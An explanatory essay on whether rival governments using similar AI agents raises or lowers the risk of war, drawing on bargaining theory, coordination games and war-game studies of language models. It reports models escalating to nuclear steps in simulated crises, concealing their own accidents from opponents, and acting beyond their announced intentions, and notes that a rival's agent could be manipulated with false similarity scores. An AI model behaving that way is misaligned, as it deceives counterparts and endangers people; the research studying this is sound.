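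Two agents can know each other's estimates and still disagree. In a case adapted from another of Aumann's examples, there are four equally likely situations, and an attack is coming in the first and the fourth. Agent 1 can tell only whether the situation is one of the first two or one of the last two. Agent 2 can tell only whether it is the fourth. In the first situation, agent 1 puts the chance of attack at 1/2 and agent 2 puts it at 1/3. Each can work out the other's estimate, but they still differ. Agent 2 can't rule out the third situation, in which agent 1 would not know agent 2's estimate. If they announce their estimates in turn, agent 2 can exclude the third situation and both settle on 1/2.

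Fey and Ramsay (2007), in *Mutual Optimism and War*, apply this reasoning to conflict. In their example, Alice and Bob each look at their own die and may then bet that it shows the higher number. The bet goes ahead only if both agree, and both then pay a small fee. A naive player would bet on a 4 or more. But if Bob bets only on a 4 or more, Alice can at best tie with a 4, so she should refuse. Bob can reason the same way, so a 5 is a bad bet too, and in the end neither should bet even on a 6. Fey and Ramsay conclude that rational opponents with a common prior would not fight merely because both are optimistic, since each would treat the other's willingness to fight as evidence that its own chances are worse.

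Their proof assumes that either side can choose a settlement and prevent the war. In *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War* (2011), Slantchev and Tarar objected that no state can impose peace on an opponent that prefers to fight. In their model, one side, A, makes a final offer without knowing how strong the other side, B, is. Suppose B would win a war 70% of the time if it is strong and 30% if it is weak, and fighting would lose each side the equivalent of 10% of the territory. A strong B would then accept any offer of at least 60% of the territory, and a weak B any offer of at least 20%. Offering 60% ensures peace, but if A thinks B is less than two-thirds likely to be strong, A does better on average by offering 20% and risking war.

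Sharing a prior does not prevent war here. If both agents learned from the same texts that half of armies like B's are strong, when in fact 80% are, A offers 20% and four disputes in five end in war. With an accurate prior, A would have offered 60% and there would have been no wars. B's agent holds the same mistaken prior, but this doesn't affect the outcome because B already knows how strong its own army is.

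B can't convince A just by claiming to be strong, either. As Fearon points out, a weak state would make the same claim if it earned a better offer. On 18 July 1914, Germany's secretary of state predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg" over Austria's plans to crush Serbia. Three days later, Russia's foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia, but such warnings did little to change German leaders' minds. Mobilising troops is more convincing than talk because it is costly, but it can also start the war.

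If A knew which model B used, it could run that model to predict how B would interpret public information, though this would not reveal B's secrets. Lederman's *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* also shows that agents with the same prior can know each other's estimates and still differ if it is not common knowledge that they share the prior. Two governments that bought their agents from different contractors may well share a prior without this being common knowledge.

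Language models don't necessarily revise their beliefs as Aumann's theorem requires. In another version of the debates, Prasad and Nguyen showed each copy the other's stated confidence. Average confidence still rose from 63.5% to 74.2%, and both copies ended above 75% in a third of the debates. The copies may have revised their estimates badly, or each may have dismissed the other's number as a bluff.

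### Beliefs that are dangerous because both sides hold them

Agreement on who would win can calm a dispute, because a higher chance for one side means a lower chance for the other. But a belief that gives both sides a reason to fight is more dangerous when both hold it.

One such belief is that striking first pays. Let p_f be A's chance of winning if A attacks first, and p_s its chance if B does. A settlement holds only if neither side would gain by a surprise attack, so Fearon's range becomes

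p_f − c_A < x < p_s + c_B.

Suppose striking first gives no real advantage, but both agents have learned that whoever does so wins 65% of the time. A now needs at least 55% of the territory to refrain from attacking, and B will leave it at most 45%, so no stable deal exists even though the agents agree on every number. If they thought that the attacker won 55% of the time, stable deals would give A 45–55% of the territory, a range half its normal width. Fearon considers a narrower range a more realistic danger than having no stable deal at all. He notes that European leaders in 1914 had extreme views about the advantage of striking first, yet they had lived in peace with the same military technology before that July.

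A narrower range makes the belief that an attack is imminent more dangerous. If the territory is split evenly and both agents give the attacker a 55% chance of winning, peace is worth 0.5 to A, attacking a passive B is worth 0.45, fighting after both attack at once is worth 0.4, and waiting for B to attack is worth 0.35. A prefers peace if it trusts B not to attack, but once it puts the chance of an attack above 50%, it does better by striking first. The same is true of B. The three models that Spiro tested overestimated the chance of events by 7 to 14 percentage points. An error of that size would raise an estimate of 45% above the 50% threshold and give an agent a reason to attack, and both agents could make the same error.

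The economist Thomas Schelling called this the "reciprocal fear of surprise attack". Fearon doubts that it causes war between rational states, because two governments that both want peace should be able to say so. A shared false alarm weakens that objection. If A's agent has mistaken a medical drill for an invasion, A will expect B to deny planning an attack whether or not B is planning one.

Two agents can also both underestimate the costs of a war. If both put the costs at 0.02 per side instead of the true 0.1, the range of possible deals shrinks to 4 percentage points. This raises the chance that no deal remains from about 2% to 34% when the agents' errors correlate at 0.8 and neither agent favors its own side. Overestimating the costs is safer because it leaves the agents' governments more room to settle.

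The belief that concessions invite aggression has a similar effect. Suppose each side claims the whole territory, so that any compromise is a concession, and each expects a concession to encourage later demands that reduce its payoff by another 0.1. A will then accept no less than 50% and B will concede no more than 50%, so no settlement makes both better off than war. The belief is sometimes correct. Fearon describes how a leader may rationally fight a damaging war to avoid looking like an easy target, and some accounts explain the American interventions in Korea and Vietnam this way. But two agents trained on the same histories may both apply the lesson to an opponent that a compromise would have satisfied.

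A shared forecast can also start a war. If both sides' agents predict that A will soon be much stronger, B may prefer to fight now, because A can't commit now to limiting its demands later. In Fearon's analysis, such preventive wars occur partly because the two sides agree about the coming shift. But because A's agent makes the same forecast, A can at least see why B is afraid, and may give up some of its expected gains to avoid an attack.

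## When similar agents make the same choice at the same time

In the bargaining examples, governments made the decisions and agents only supplied estimates. Some agents will make decisions themselves, such as whether to fire on an approaching drone. It then matters how often two opposing agents make the same wrong choice in the same crisis.

If each of two agents wrongly chooses to attack in 10% of crises, the arithmetic is the same as for the border monitors' false alarms. When one attack is enough to start a war, replacing independent agents with ones that always choose alike lowers the risk of war in a given crisis from 19% to 10%. But if either government would let a single strike pass, war starts only when both sides attack, and the same change raises the risk from 1% to 10%.

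Many real crises probably lie between these extremes. Suppose an attack by one side leads to war with probability s, and attacks by both sides always do. If each agent attacks with probability p, and both attack with probability B, then

P(war) = 2s(p − B) + B = 2sp + (1 − 2s)B.

Making the agents more alike raises B but leaves p unchanged, so it makes war more likely if governments usually let a single strike pass (s below one half) and less likely if they usually retaliate (s above one half). If s is exactly one half, war breaks out in 10% of crises however strongly the agents' errors correlate.

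A shared bias towards attacking raises the risk of war in every case. If it doubles each agent's chance of attacking from 10% to 20%, the risk from independent agents rises from 19% to 36% when one attack is enough to start a war, and from 1% to 4% when both agents must attack. For agents that always choose alike, the risk rises from 10% to 20% in both cases. So if two governments replaced independent agents with a shared model that was twice as aggressive, the risk would rise from 19% to 20% even where one attack is enough, although correlation alone would have lowered it to 10%.

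### Three games

These calculations assume that each agent makes a given choice with a fixed probability. In game theory, each agent chooses based on what the other may do, and the payoffs determine whether making the same choice is good for both. The table gives one agent's payoffs in three standard games, and the other's mirror them. The payoffs for the prisoner's dilemma and chicken come from *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026), which tested language models on both games.

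| | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Chicken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| This agent holds back, the other attacks | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| This agent attacks, the other holds back | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Both attack | 1 | 1 | −10 |
| Average if each attacks 10% of the time, independently | 1.90 | 2.62 | −0.10 |
| Average if each attacks 10% of the time, always together | 1.90 | 2.80 | −1.00 |

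In the *prisoner's dilemma*, an agent gains one point by attacking, whatever the other does, so two agents that both attack get 1 point each instead of the 2 they would get if neither did. In the *stag hunt*, an agent does best by making the same choice as the other. The name comes from two hunters who can catch a stag only together, though either can catch a hare alone. The fear of surprise attack has the same structure, and the payoffs here are the earlier ones on a different scale. *Chicken* is an anti-coordination game, in which the players do well only if they choose differently. Two drivers speed towards each other, and each wants the other to swerve.

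The last two rows show the effect of similarity when it changes nothing except how often the choices match. If a, b, c and d are the payoffs in the first four rows, from top to bottom, and the choices correlate at r, then the average payoff changes by

r p(1 − p)(a + d − b − c).

Making the same choice helps in the stag hunt and does serious damage in chicken. In this prisoner's dilemma it makes no difference on average, so similarity can help only if it leads the agents to attack less often.

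### Cooperating with a near copy

In the 1980s the writer Douglas Hofstadter argued that similarity should have this effect, and called the reasoning *superrationality*. Two agents that think in exactly the same way will reach the same decision, so either both hold back and get 2 points each, or both attack and get 1 point each. An agent that understands this should hold back. Game theorists call holding back *cooperating* and attacking *defecting*.

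The argument also applies to agents that are similar but not identical. Suppose the other agent makes the same choice as the first with probability b and otherwise defects. Cooperating is then worth 2b points on average and defecting is worth 1, so cooperating is better if b is above one half. If mutual cooperation were worth 5 points instead of 2, cooperating would be better if b were above one fifth.

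Causal decision theorists reject superrationality because they hold that an agent should consider only what its choice will cause, and one agent's choice does not cause the other's. Defecting adds a point whatever the other agent decides, even against an exact copy. Defenders of superrationality reply that an agent's choice is strong evidence of what its copy will do, and that ignoring this evidence predictably leaves both worse off. Philosophers have argued over this issue for decades without settling it.

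Oesterheld and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, avoid the dispute by asking what the agents' owners should do. In their model, each owner chooses an agent, and the agents learn roughly how different they are before they act. In one example, each owner sets a threshold for their agent. Each agent then receives a number equal to the gap between the two thresholds plus its own random amount between 0 and 1, and cooperates if that number is no higher than its threshold. The payoffs are 3 for mutual cooperation, 4 for defecting against a cooperator, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating with a defector.

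If both thresholds are 1, both agents always cooperate, and neither owner can gain by changing its threshold. If one owner lowers its threshold to 0.9, its agent defects 20% of the time, because the 0.1 gap between the thresholds is also added to the number the agent receives. The other agent's number rises by 0.1 too, so that agent defects 10% of the time. The first owner gains 0.2 points from its own agent's defections and loses 0.3 from the other's.

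This works only if the agents receive credible information about their similarity. If the number is uninformative, both owners face the ordinary prisoner's dilemma. Training also does not reliably lead to the cooperative solution. When Oesterheld and colleagues trained pairs of neural networks on a more complex version of the game, the 26 runs that began with random networks generally ended in mutual defection. When they first trained each network to cooperate with copies of itself and defect against random opponents, 26 of 28 runs ended in partial cooperation.

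### How language models respond to similarity

Kundu and colleagues told nine language models how similar the other agent's decision-making was to theirs, on a scale from 0% to 100%. Without a score, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time. When given a score, six models cooperated more as it rose, and always cooperated once it reached somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected even at 100%, tending to treat the other agent as a separate decision-maker that it could not influence. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in 70% of runs at a score of 80%, but its cooperation rate fell back to zero as the score rose further.

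The models were poor at judging which similarity scores to trust. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude cooperated even when the score supposedly came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls, which carry no information about how an agent makes decisions. When models rated their own similarity to another model from its answers and explanations, they often gave high ratings even on a difficult exam where their answers mostly differed. A government could exploit this by giving a rival's agent a false similarity score, so that the rival's agent held back while the government's own agent attacked.

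Models also cooperate for reasons unrelated to similarity. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, had four older open models play 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. When asked to choose without reasoning first, Llama-3-70B and two Qwen models cooperated in every round, with copies of themselves and with one another. The smaller Llama-3-8B nearly always defected against its own copy. Every pairing of this model with a larger one ended in mutual defection, because the larger model defected in response.

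A government that knew only which model family its rival's agent came from would have predicted these results incorrectly. The two Llama models, though from the same family, ended up defecting against each other, while the larger one cooperated throughout with models from another company.

The larger models' cooperation also depended on the words "Cooperate" and "Defect". They still cooperated at least 89% of the time after Lekeas and Stamatopoulos removed the game's name and rescaled its payoffs. When the researchers also renamed the actions "Circle" and "Square", the rate fell to between 36% and 52%. Letting the models reason first reduced cooperation too, and Llama-3-70B then defected almost every time. A crisis described in military language, as in a war game, may not lead models to cooperate in the same way.

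### Matching and differing

In the stag hunt, similar agents tend to make the same choice, but that choice may be to attack. With the payoffs in the table, two agents that always choose alike average 2.8 points if they attack 10% of the time, but only 1.2 if they attack 90% of the time.

Most of the models that Kundu and colleagues tested usually cooperated in the stag hunt when given no similarity score. Low scores made them switch more often to the hare, the safe choice for a hunter. In the military version of the game, the equivalent choice is to attack, so telling an agent that its opponent thinks differently could make it more aggressive, although nobody tested that version.

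*Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models can match or differ when they have a reason to. The study gave 16 models and 301 people 12 simple requests, such as naming a city or a colour. Some participants only had to give a valid answer. Others had to match an unseen partner's answer or give a different one. People could earn a dollar for succeeding, while the instructions to the models mentioned an unspecified reward.

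| Pairs that gave the same answer | No reason to match or differ | Reward for matching | Reward for differing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| Two copies of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Two different models | 37% | 53% | 9% |

Copies of the same model adjusted in the right direction both when they had to match and when they had to differ. They were more than twice as good as people at matching, but when they had to differ, they gave the same answer about seven times as often as people did. Pairing different models removed two-thirds of these collisions. The collision rate also varied widely between models. Copies of Gemma 3 27B gave the same answer 93% of the time when they were supposed to differ, compared with 11% for copies of DeepSeek-R1.

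The models usually wrote in their reasoning that they needed an obscure answer to differ from their partner. A likely problem is that two copies treat the same answer as obscure. Telling models that their partner was an identical copy made little difference on average, although models without built-in reasoning improved. Having each copy list up to 100 valid answers and pick one at random helped more, cutting collisions to 12%.

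### Who gives way in chicken

Chicken is the hardest of the three games for copies. Two identical agents with no randomness, given the same information, will always choose alike, so they can never reach an outcome where only one gives way. They would both attack if, for example, each concluded that the other would give way because a collision would do so much damage.

One solution is to assign roles, as a traffic rule does when it gives priority to the car on the right. Another is for each agent to choose at random. With the payoffs in the table, if each agent attacks 10% of the time, neither can gain by changing its own rate, and both attack in 1% of crises. But each agent needs its own random numbers. If both use the same sequence, both attack in 10% of crises, and the average loss is ten times as large.

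In this version of chicken, two agents that know they are alike can also do well by both holding back. Kundu and colleagues found that giving models almost any similarity score made them hold back more often, and usually every time. The exception was a score of 0%, which led Gemma 4 31B to attack every time and Gemini 3 Flash to attack 30% of the time. Some reasoned that an agent completely unlike them would make the opposite choice and give way. Two copies of Gemma given this false score would both attack every time.

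Training can also keep copies from learning to take turns or divide roles. Karuturi, Bukkapatnam and colleagues, in *The Symmetry Trap* (2026), proved this for agents that start with identical weights and learn by gradient steps in a symmetric anti-coordination game. A gradient step changes each weight in the direction that improves the agent's payoff. In the chicken table, if the other agent attacks with probability q, raising one's own chance of attacking changes the average payoff at a rate of

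1 − 10q.

If both agents attack 5% of the time, each gains by attacking more, so both do. If both attack 20% of the time, each gains by attacking less. In either case, both change by the same amount until they reach 10%, where they stay. But if one starts at 11% and the other at 9%, the first gains by attacking more and the second by attacking less. The gap grows until the first always attacks and the second always gives way.

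A small difference is enough in this simple example. For more general cases, Karuturi and colleagues derive a minimum diversity below which the agents remain trapped, and report that experiments with learning agents and language models fit the theory. But the theorem has limited reach, because two governments' agents would rarely learn from identical starting weights and perfectly mirrored experience. In the chicken example, breaking the symmetry also raises the combined payoff only from −0.2 to 0, and leaves one side always giving way.

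### Many agents in one environment

The effects of correlation grow with the number of agents. Suppose ten border posts each have an agent that wrongly opens fire in 10% of crises. If the agents err independently, at least one post fires in 65% of crises. If they always choose alike, the chance that any post fires falls to 10%, but all ten then fire together. Independent agents would all fire together in about one in ten billion crises.

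Agents that need to spread out face a different problem. Suppose N identical agents each choose one of N supply routes at random, with no way to tell themselves apart. The chance that a particular agent shares its route with at least one other is

1 − (1 − 1/N)^(N − 1).

This is 50% for two agents and approaches 63% as the number of agents grows. *Position* (2026), a paper on teams of learning agents, notes that fixed roles or identity numbers solve the problem when the best assignment never changes. If a route closes, the agents may need to coordinate again. According to *The Clone Game*, a population can score perfectly on standard measures of strategic play even if its members all collide or all fall to the same attack.

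Similar agents can also exhaust a resource that all of them need. *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which four copies of one model managed electricity for four simulated users who shared an energy reserve, and each agent had to keep its own user supplied. The instructions warned that heavy withdrawals could reduce the reserve's future capacity, but the agents could not communicate. The reserve refilled fastest when half full and not at all once empty.

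The researchers ran separate groups of GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3 for 24 rounds. When the reserve could refill fast enough to meet demand, groups of all three models preserved it. When demand was 20% higher than the maximum refill rate, 29 of 30 groups effectively emptied it. They could have avoided this by cutting flexible consumption or contributing more of their daytime surplus. A computer search found a common policy that kept the reserve healthy, and also found that even self-interested users would have preserved it if they had given enough weight to later rounds.

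More reasoning helped the Gemini groups considerably but did not help the others. The experiment can't show that similarity caused the depletion, because Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested no mixed groups. Groups of different models, or of people, might have emptied the reserve too. But the experiment does show that agents similar enough to reason alike don't automatically work out that if one of them held back, the others would too.

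Traders in financial markets sometimes *herd*, meaning that they ignore their own information and follow the crowd, which can inflate a price bubble. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025), Federal Reserve economists Hansen and Lee repeated an earlier herding experiment with four language models in place of finance professionals. Each trader saw an asset's price, the earlier trades, and a private signal about the asset's value that was right 70% of the time.

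The models followed their private signals in 97% of decisions, compared with 51% for the professionals. The professionals traded the same way whatever their signal 12% of the time, which the models never did. On this evidence, AI traders might cause fewer bubbles.

This apparent independence was partly a shared mistake. In about 37% of the models' decisions, the earlier trades were informative enough that following the crowd would have been more profitable, but none of the four models ever did so. In one case, earlier traders had mostly bought and the price was 62. Claude 3.7 Sonnet used only the signal's accuracy to value the asset, at 70 after a good signal and 30 after a bad one. The correct values, given the earlier trades, were 96 and 83, so it should have bought either way. When Hansen and Lee instructed the models to make optimal decisions, the models traded the same way regardless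 of the signal 59% of the time.

The models followed their signals 99% of the time when green meant good news and red meant bad. When Hansen and Lee reversed the colours, that fell to 51%, and in 25% of decisions the models traded in the wrong direction. The models had evidently learned the usual meanings of the colours so well that they sometimes followed those instead of their instructions.

Other simulations are less reassuring about bubbles. *Machine Spirits* (2026) found that markets of language-model agents can behave in many ways, that it is hard to predict whether a bubble will form, and that agents trying to maximise earnings may make prices more volatile.

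Hansen and Lee also treat the use of similar models as a separate risk from herding. Their traders received separate signals, so even identical models would often have traded differently. Suppose ten traders' agents all follow signals that are right 70% of the time. If the signals are independent, all ten agents will be wrong about six times in a million. If all ten rely on the same news feed and interpret it the same way, they will all be wrong 30% of the time, even though none of them is copying the others.

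## What happens when a model faces a copy of itself in a simulated crisis

Researchers have had language models play the leaders of rival states in simulated crises. In *self-play* games, one model plays every side, and in *cross-play* games, different models play each other. Kundu and colleagues told their models how similar the other agent was. The two main studies described here did not, so they show how copies behave when neither has been told that it faces a copy.

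### A nuclear crisis with three models

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash lead two fictional nuclear powers in 21 games. Each pair of different models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself.

Alpha has far more nuclear weapons and a cautious leader, while Beta has a much larger army and a leader who takes risks. Two copies of a model playing these two states therefore start from different briefings. Each briefing describes the rival's leader and forces but not the model playing the rival.

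In every turn, each model assesses the situation and forecasts the other side's next move. It then announces an intended action and separately chooses its actual one, which may differ. Both sides choose at the same time from 30 steps, ranging from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Payne numbers the steps from −95 to 1,000 but shows the models only descriptions. The side that takes the higher step gains territory, and a lead of five points wins the game. Steps at the nuclear level also carry a 5–15% risk of an accident that makes them more drastic, and only the side that had the accident learns that it was one.

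The three self-play games went very differently.

| Model on both sides | Scenario | First step at the nuclear level | End of the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | A rising power challenges a declining one, no deadline | Turn 4 | Turn 7, outright win |
| GPT-5.2 | Allies watch for signs of weakness, no deadline | Turn 6 | Turn 40 (the limit), almost level |
| Gemini 3 Flash | A race for scarce minerals, 15-turn deadline | Turn 1 | Turn 9 |

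In this comparison, "nuclear" evidently includes mere announcements. The GPT-5.2 game counts as nuclear from turn 6, although neither copy went beyond step 125, saying that nuclear weapons were under consideration. Payne's text describes turn 4 of the Claude game as nuclear use, but one copy's private reasoning in turn 5 still refers to nuclear signalling. That copy then chose a campaign of several tactical nuclear strikes.

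Payne ran each of these pairings only once, each in a different scenario, so the table can't show which model is most dangerous against its own copy. Only Gemini played under a deadline.

A better comparison comes from three games in the scenario with the watching allies. Again, there was only one game per pairing.

| Players | Highest step by either side | Length |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2 | 125, nuclear weapons "under consideration" | 40 turns |
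| GPT-5.2 and Claude | 575, a nuclear attack on a base in the enemy's homeland | 19 turns |
| Claude and Gemini | 850, a threat to destroy major cities | 16 turns |

GPT-5.2 never went above step 250 in this scenario, so Claude must have been the one that escalated to 575. Replacing Claude with a second GPT-5.2 made the crisis much calmer, but any equally restrained opponent might have had the same effect, even if it wasn't a copy. GPT-5.2's game against itself was the only one of the 21 in which neither side reached step 450, which Payne counts as tactical nuclear use.

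Payne attributes the speed of the Claude game to credibility. Each copy treated the other's threats as credible and escalated in response. But the two copies of GPT-5.2 also rated each other as highly credible, and they held back for 40 turns. Whether credibility makes a crisis more or less dangerous depends on what the opponent seems ready to do.

The two copies of Claude also made different choices. By turn 5, one was almost four points behind and close to losing. In turn 7, it threatened the other side's cities, while the other copy chose a much milder nuclear threat. The losing copy then won the game after a swing of nearly nine points.

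GPT-5.2's restraint largely disappeared in scenarios with a deadline. Against other models, it lost all four games that had no deadline and won six of the eight that did. The median of the highest step it reached in each game rose from 175 to 900. The deadline scenarios also described graver threats, such as the overthrow of the government, so the deadline may not be the only cause. Payne did not test two copies of GPT-5.2 in such a scenario. A deadline would reach both copies at once, so it could make both abandon their restraint in the same few turns.

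### Habits that all three models shared

Eight of the 30 steps are concessions, and no model chose any of them in any game. The mildest step any model took, returning its forces to their pre-crisis positions, made up about 7% of choices. The three models come from three companies, so a government could not have avoided this pattern by switching between them.

But the rules gave the models little reason to concede. A side that takes a lower step than its opponent loses territory, and several briefings warned that backing down would bring disaster. Payne's game also lacks the settlements in Fearon's model that both sides would accept, because one side's gain is always the other's loss. The tournament had no human players, so it doesn't show whether people would ever concede under the same rules.

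Nuclear threats rarely made an opponent back down. The other side de-escalated 25% of the time after a nuclear-level step. Payne's short summary for King's College London, *Shall we play a game?* (2026), gives the same figure for the use of tactical nuclear weapons, but in the paper that figure covers all nuclear-level steps, including announcements. The paper's figure for steps at 450 or above is 18%.

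Accidents occurred in 18 of the 21 games. The simulation told models about their own accidents and prompted them to consider informing the other side, but none did. Models also tended to interpret an opponent's accident as deliberate. After one accident by Claude, for example, GPT-5.2 concluded that Claude had a consistent bias towards escalation. If two copies both do not disclose their own accidents and assume the other's are deliberate, one accident could push both into an unintended crisis.

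Payne also found that GPT-5.2 sometimes projected its own way of thinking onto rivals that thought differently. Claude usually did what it had announced when the stakes were low, but when it took more drastic steps, it went further than announced 60–70% of the time. GPT-5.2 noticed this and concluded that Claude could not control its own escalation. Payne thinks Claude did this deliberately, and that GPT-5.2, which valued consistency, failed to recognise the strategy. On average, GPT-5.2 underestimated its opponents' next step by 43 points on the scale, while Gemini overestimated it by 55.

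A model that assumes its rival reasons as it does should make fewer mistakes when the rival is a copy. This is one of the better reasons to expect similar agents to avoid needless conflicts. But an accurate forecast calms a crisis only if it predicts restraint, and a copy leading a different state may still choose differently. Payne reports forecasting accuracy for all games together, so the results don't show whether models predict their copies better than they predict other models.

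### A simpler crisis, played 320 times

*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) uses many more games, so it can show more reliably how often copies act alike. In each round, two agents choose at the same time whether to attack or do nothing. The outcomes are ranked as in the prisoner's dilemma. The game ends when either agent attacks or after ten rounds, but in the basic version the agents don't know how long it will last.

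Chupilkin also ran three variations. One added a third agent, one told the agents there would be exactly ten rounds, and one let them exchange public messages. Four models each played every version 20 times. This design implies that a single model played every side in each game, though Chupilkin does not say so explicitly. The table shows the percentage of games that ended in war. The figures for each version are calculated from the overall rates and differences Chupilkin reports.

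| Model | Basic game | Three agents | Known end | Messages | All versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95 | 100 | 100 | 90 | 96.3 |
| Gemini | 90 | 100 | 100 | 50 | 85.0 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 75 | 95 | 100 | 30 | 75.0 |
| Claude Sonnet | 0 | 30 | 100 | 0 | 32.5 |
| All models | 65 | 81.3 | 100 | 42.5 | 72.2 |

In the basic game, the outcome depended heavily on the model. Sonnet never attacked, while GPT-5 nearly always ended up at war. But telling the agents when the game would end led to war in every game with every model. Their private reasoning often followed a textbook argument called *backward induction*. In the last round, there is no future cooperation to protect, so both sides should attack. If both will attack then, neither has a reason to hold back in the round before, and so on back to the first round. This one added fact removed the differences in outcome between four models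 from three companies, so two governments that had chosen different models for the sake of diversity would have gained nothing by doing so in this version of the game.

Letting the agents send messages reduced the share of games that ended in war from 65% to 42.5%. The messages themselves can't explain most of this drop, because an agent could read the other's message only in the next round, and nearly all the wars in both versions began in the first round. Knowing that they could communicate must have made the agents less inclined to attack. Some agents used their messages to propose rules for keeping the peace. One GPT-5 agent suggested that each side announce any attack a round in advance, which would remove the fear of a surprise.

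### Did the copies act alike?

At first sight, the copies in Chupilkin's basic game made the same choice more often than chance would predict. Both attacked in 27 of the 80 games, only one did in 25, and neither did in 28. Overall, agents attacked in 79 of 160 decisions. If each agent had attacked independently at that rate, both would have attacked in about 20 games, only one in about 40 games, and neither in about 20.

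This comparison pools four different models, so it would produce excess matches even if each model's copies chose independently. The reasoning is the same as in Eckhardt and Lee's calculation, with peaceful and aggressive models in place of easy and hard inputs. Two copies of Sonnet match because Sonnet doesn't attack, and two copies of GPT-5 often match because GPT-5 usually attacks.

To remove this effect, suppose that each copy of a model attacks with probability p, independently of the other copy. The chance of peace is then

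(1 − p)².

Peace held in 5% of GPT-5's basic games, which gives p = 0.78. The value of p is 0.68 for Gemini, 0.50 for GPT-5 Mini and 0 for Sonnet.

| Outcome of the 80 basic games | All agents independent, same rate | Copies independent, each model's own rate | Actual games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both attack | 20 | 26 | 27 |
| One attacks | 40 | 26 | 25 |
| Neither attacks | 20 | 28 | 28 |

The last row had to match in the second and third columns because the peaceful games determine p. The remaining 52 games could have split differently, but they split almost exactly as they would if the copies had chosen independently. With messages, both copies attacked in 7 games, compared with about 12 expected from independent choices. That difference may be chance, but it doesn't suggest that copies tend to attack together.

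The 25 one-sided attacks are the clearest evidence that copies can act differently. The two agents had received the same instructions except for a letter identifying them as A or B, yet one attacked and the other did nothing. Because the models' output is partly random, two copies will sometimes choose differently when both options are reasonably likely. Chupilkin reports the split only for all four models combined, so copies of a particular model could still have matched more often than they would have by choosing independently.

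### Copies compared with other opponents

Chupilkin ran no games between different models, but the results allow a rough estimate of how such games would have gone. The agents had no information about their opponent, so a model's first-round choice could not have depended on which model it faced, and 51 of the 52 wars in the basic game began in that round.

If Sonnet had played GPT-5, war would have broken out in about 78% of games, always because GPT-5 attacked. Two copies of Sonnet never fought, and two copies of GPT-5 fought in 95% of games, which averages to 47.5%. More generally, if two models attack with probabilities p and q, the average risk of war in their two self-play games is lower than the risk in cross-play by

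(p − q)² / 2.

The formula applies when one attack is enough to start a war and every agent chooses independently. If two governments each pick one of the four models at random, separately, war breaks out 74% of the time and both sides attack 24% of the time. If they always end up with the same model, those figures are 65% and 33%. As with the border monitors, sharing a model makes it less likely that at least one side attacks but more likely that both do.

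This advantage comes only from grouping the aggressive agents together, which leaves more games in which both sides are peaceful. The copies do not need to recognise or trust each other. The advantage holds only on average across the models the two sides might share. Two governments that both chose GPT-5 would be at war more often than if one of them had chosen any of the other three models.

In longer games, a model's conduct can depend heavily on its opponents. *SocialGym* (2026) includes the party game Werewolf, in which a few players secretly play wolves and the rest try to identify them. GPT-5-mini won 89% of games as the wolves against other models, but only 37% against its own copies. Copies might be harder to fool because they share the same tricks, or GPT-5-mini might simply be better at finding wolves than the average opponent. Either way, its results against other models would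 have poorly predicted its results against itself. Payne's three games with the watching allies include both kinds of opponent in one crisis, but each pairing played only one game, so luck could explain much of the difference.

### One model playing eight nations

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), an influential early study, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had a single model play all eight nations in each 14-day simulation. Every day, each nation chose from 27 kinds of action, ranging from peace talks to nuclear attack. They tested five models that are now long out of date, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.0. All five escalated, sometimes suddenly, and the researchers found no predictable pattern in the timing. The most aggressive was a version of GPT-4 that had received no preference training.

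Because one model played every nation, the study could not show whether a mix of different models would have been calmer. Eight copies of an aggressive model can provoke one another, but eight different models that are equally aggressive might do the same.

In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) repeated part of the experiment with Mistral-7B, a small open model. They scored each action on a scale from −2, for steps such as peace talks, to 60, for nuclear escalation, and ran each version of the simulation ten times.

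| Change to the simulation | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.37 | – |
| Less randomness in the model's choice of words | 3.96 | 38% |
| Almost no randomness | 3.33 | 48% |
| Instruction to weigh goals against unintended reactions | 4.61 | 28% |
| Instruction to think about de-escalation first | 2.76 | 57% |

The last instruction also eliminated nuclear attacks, which were already rare. A short summary of research on escalation reduced the score by only 8%. All versions still escalated somewhat over the 14 days. Elbaum and Panter did not measure whether the nations achieved their goals, so some of those that escalated less may have given up something their governments would have wanted.

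Reducing randomness made the copies more alike, but escalation scores fell by almost half, which suggests that likeness alone did not drive escalation. A possible reason for the drop is that randomness occasionally leads one nation to take a drastic step, and the other seven then respond. This experiment can't separate the effect of likeness from the effect of more frequent unusual steps, since the same setting changes both.

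### Three explanations for escalation

Researchers disagree about why models escalate in these games, and the reason affects whether it matters which models two opponents use. Payne emphasises differences between models, and suggests that preference training made GPT-5.2 restrained. If he is right, two governments using the same model would share its tendency to escalate or hold back, and choosing a different model could change how a crisis goes.

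A second explanation is the text that all the models learned from. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, report that Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie take this view, arguing that writing about nuclear strategy covers threats and deterrence far more than how to calm a crisis. If so, models from competing companies could share the bias, and switching suppliers might not remove it.

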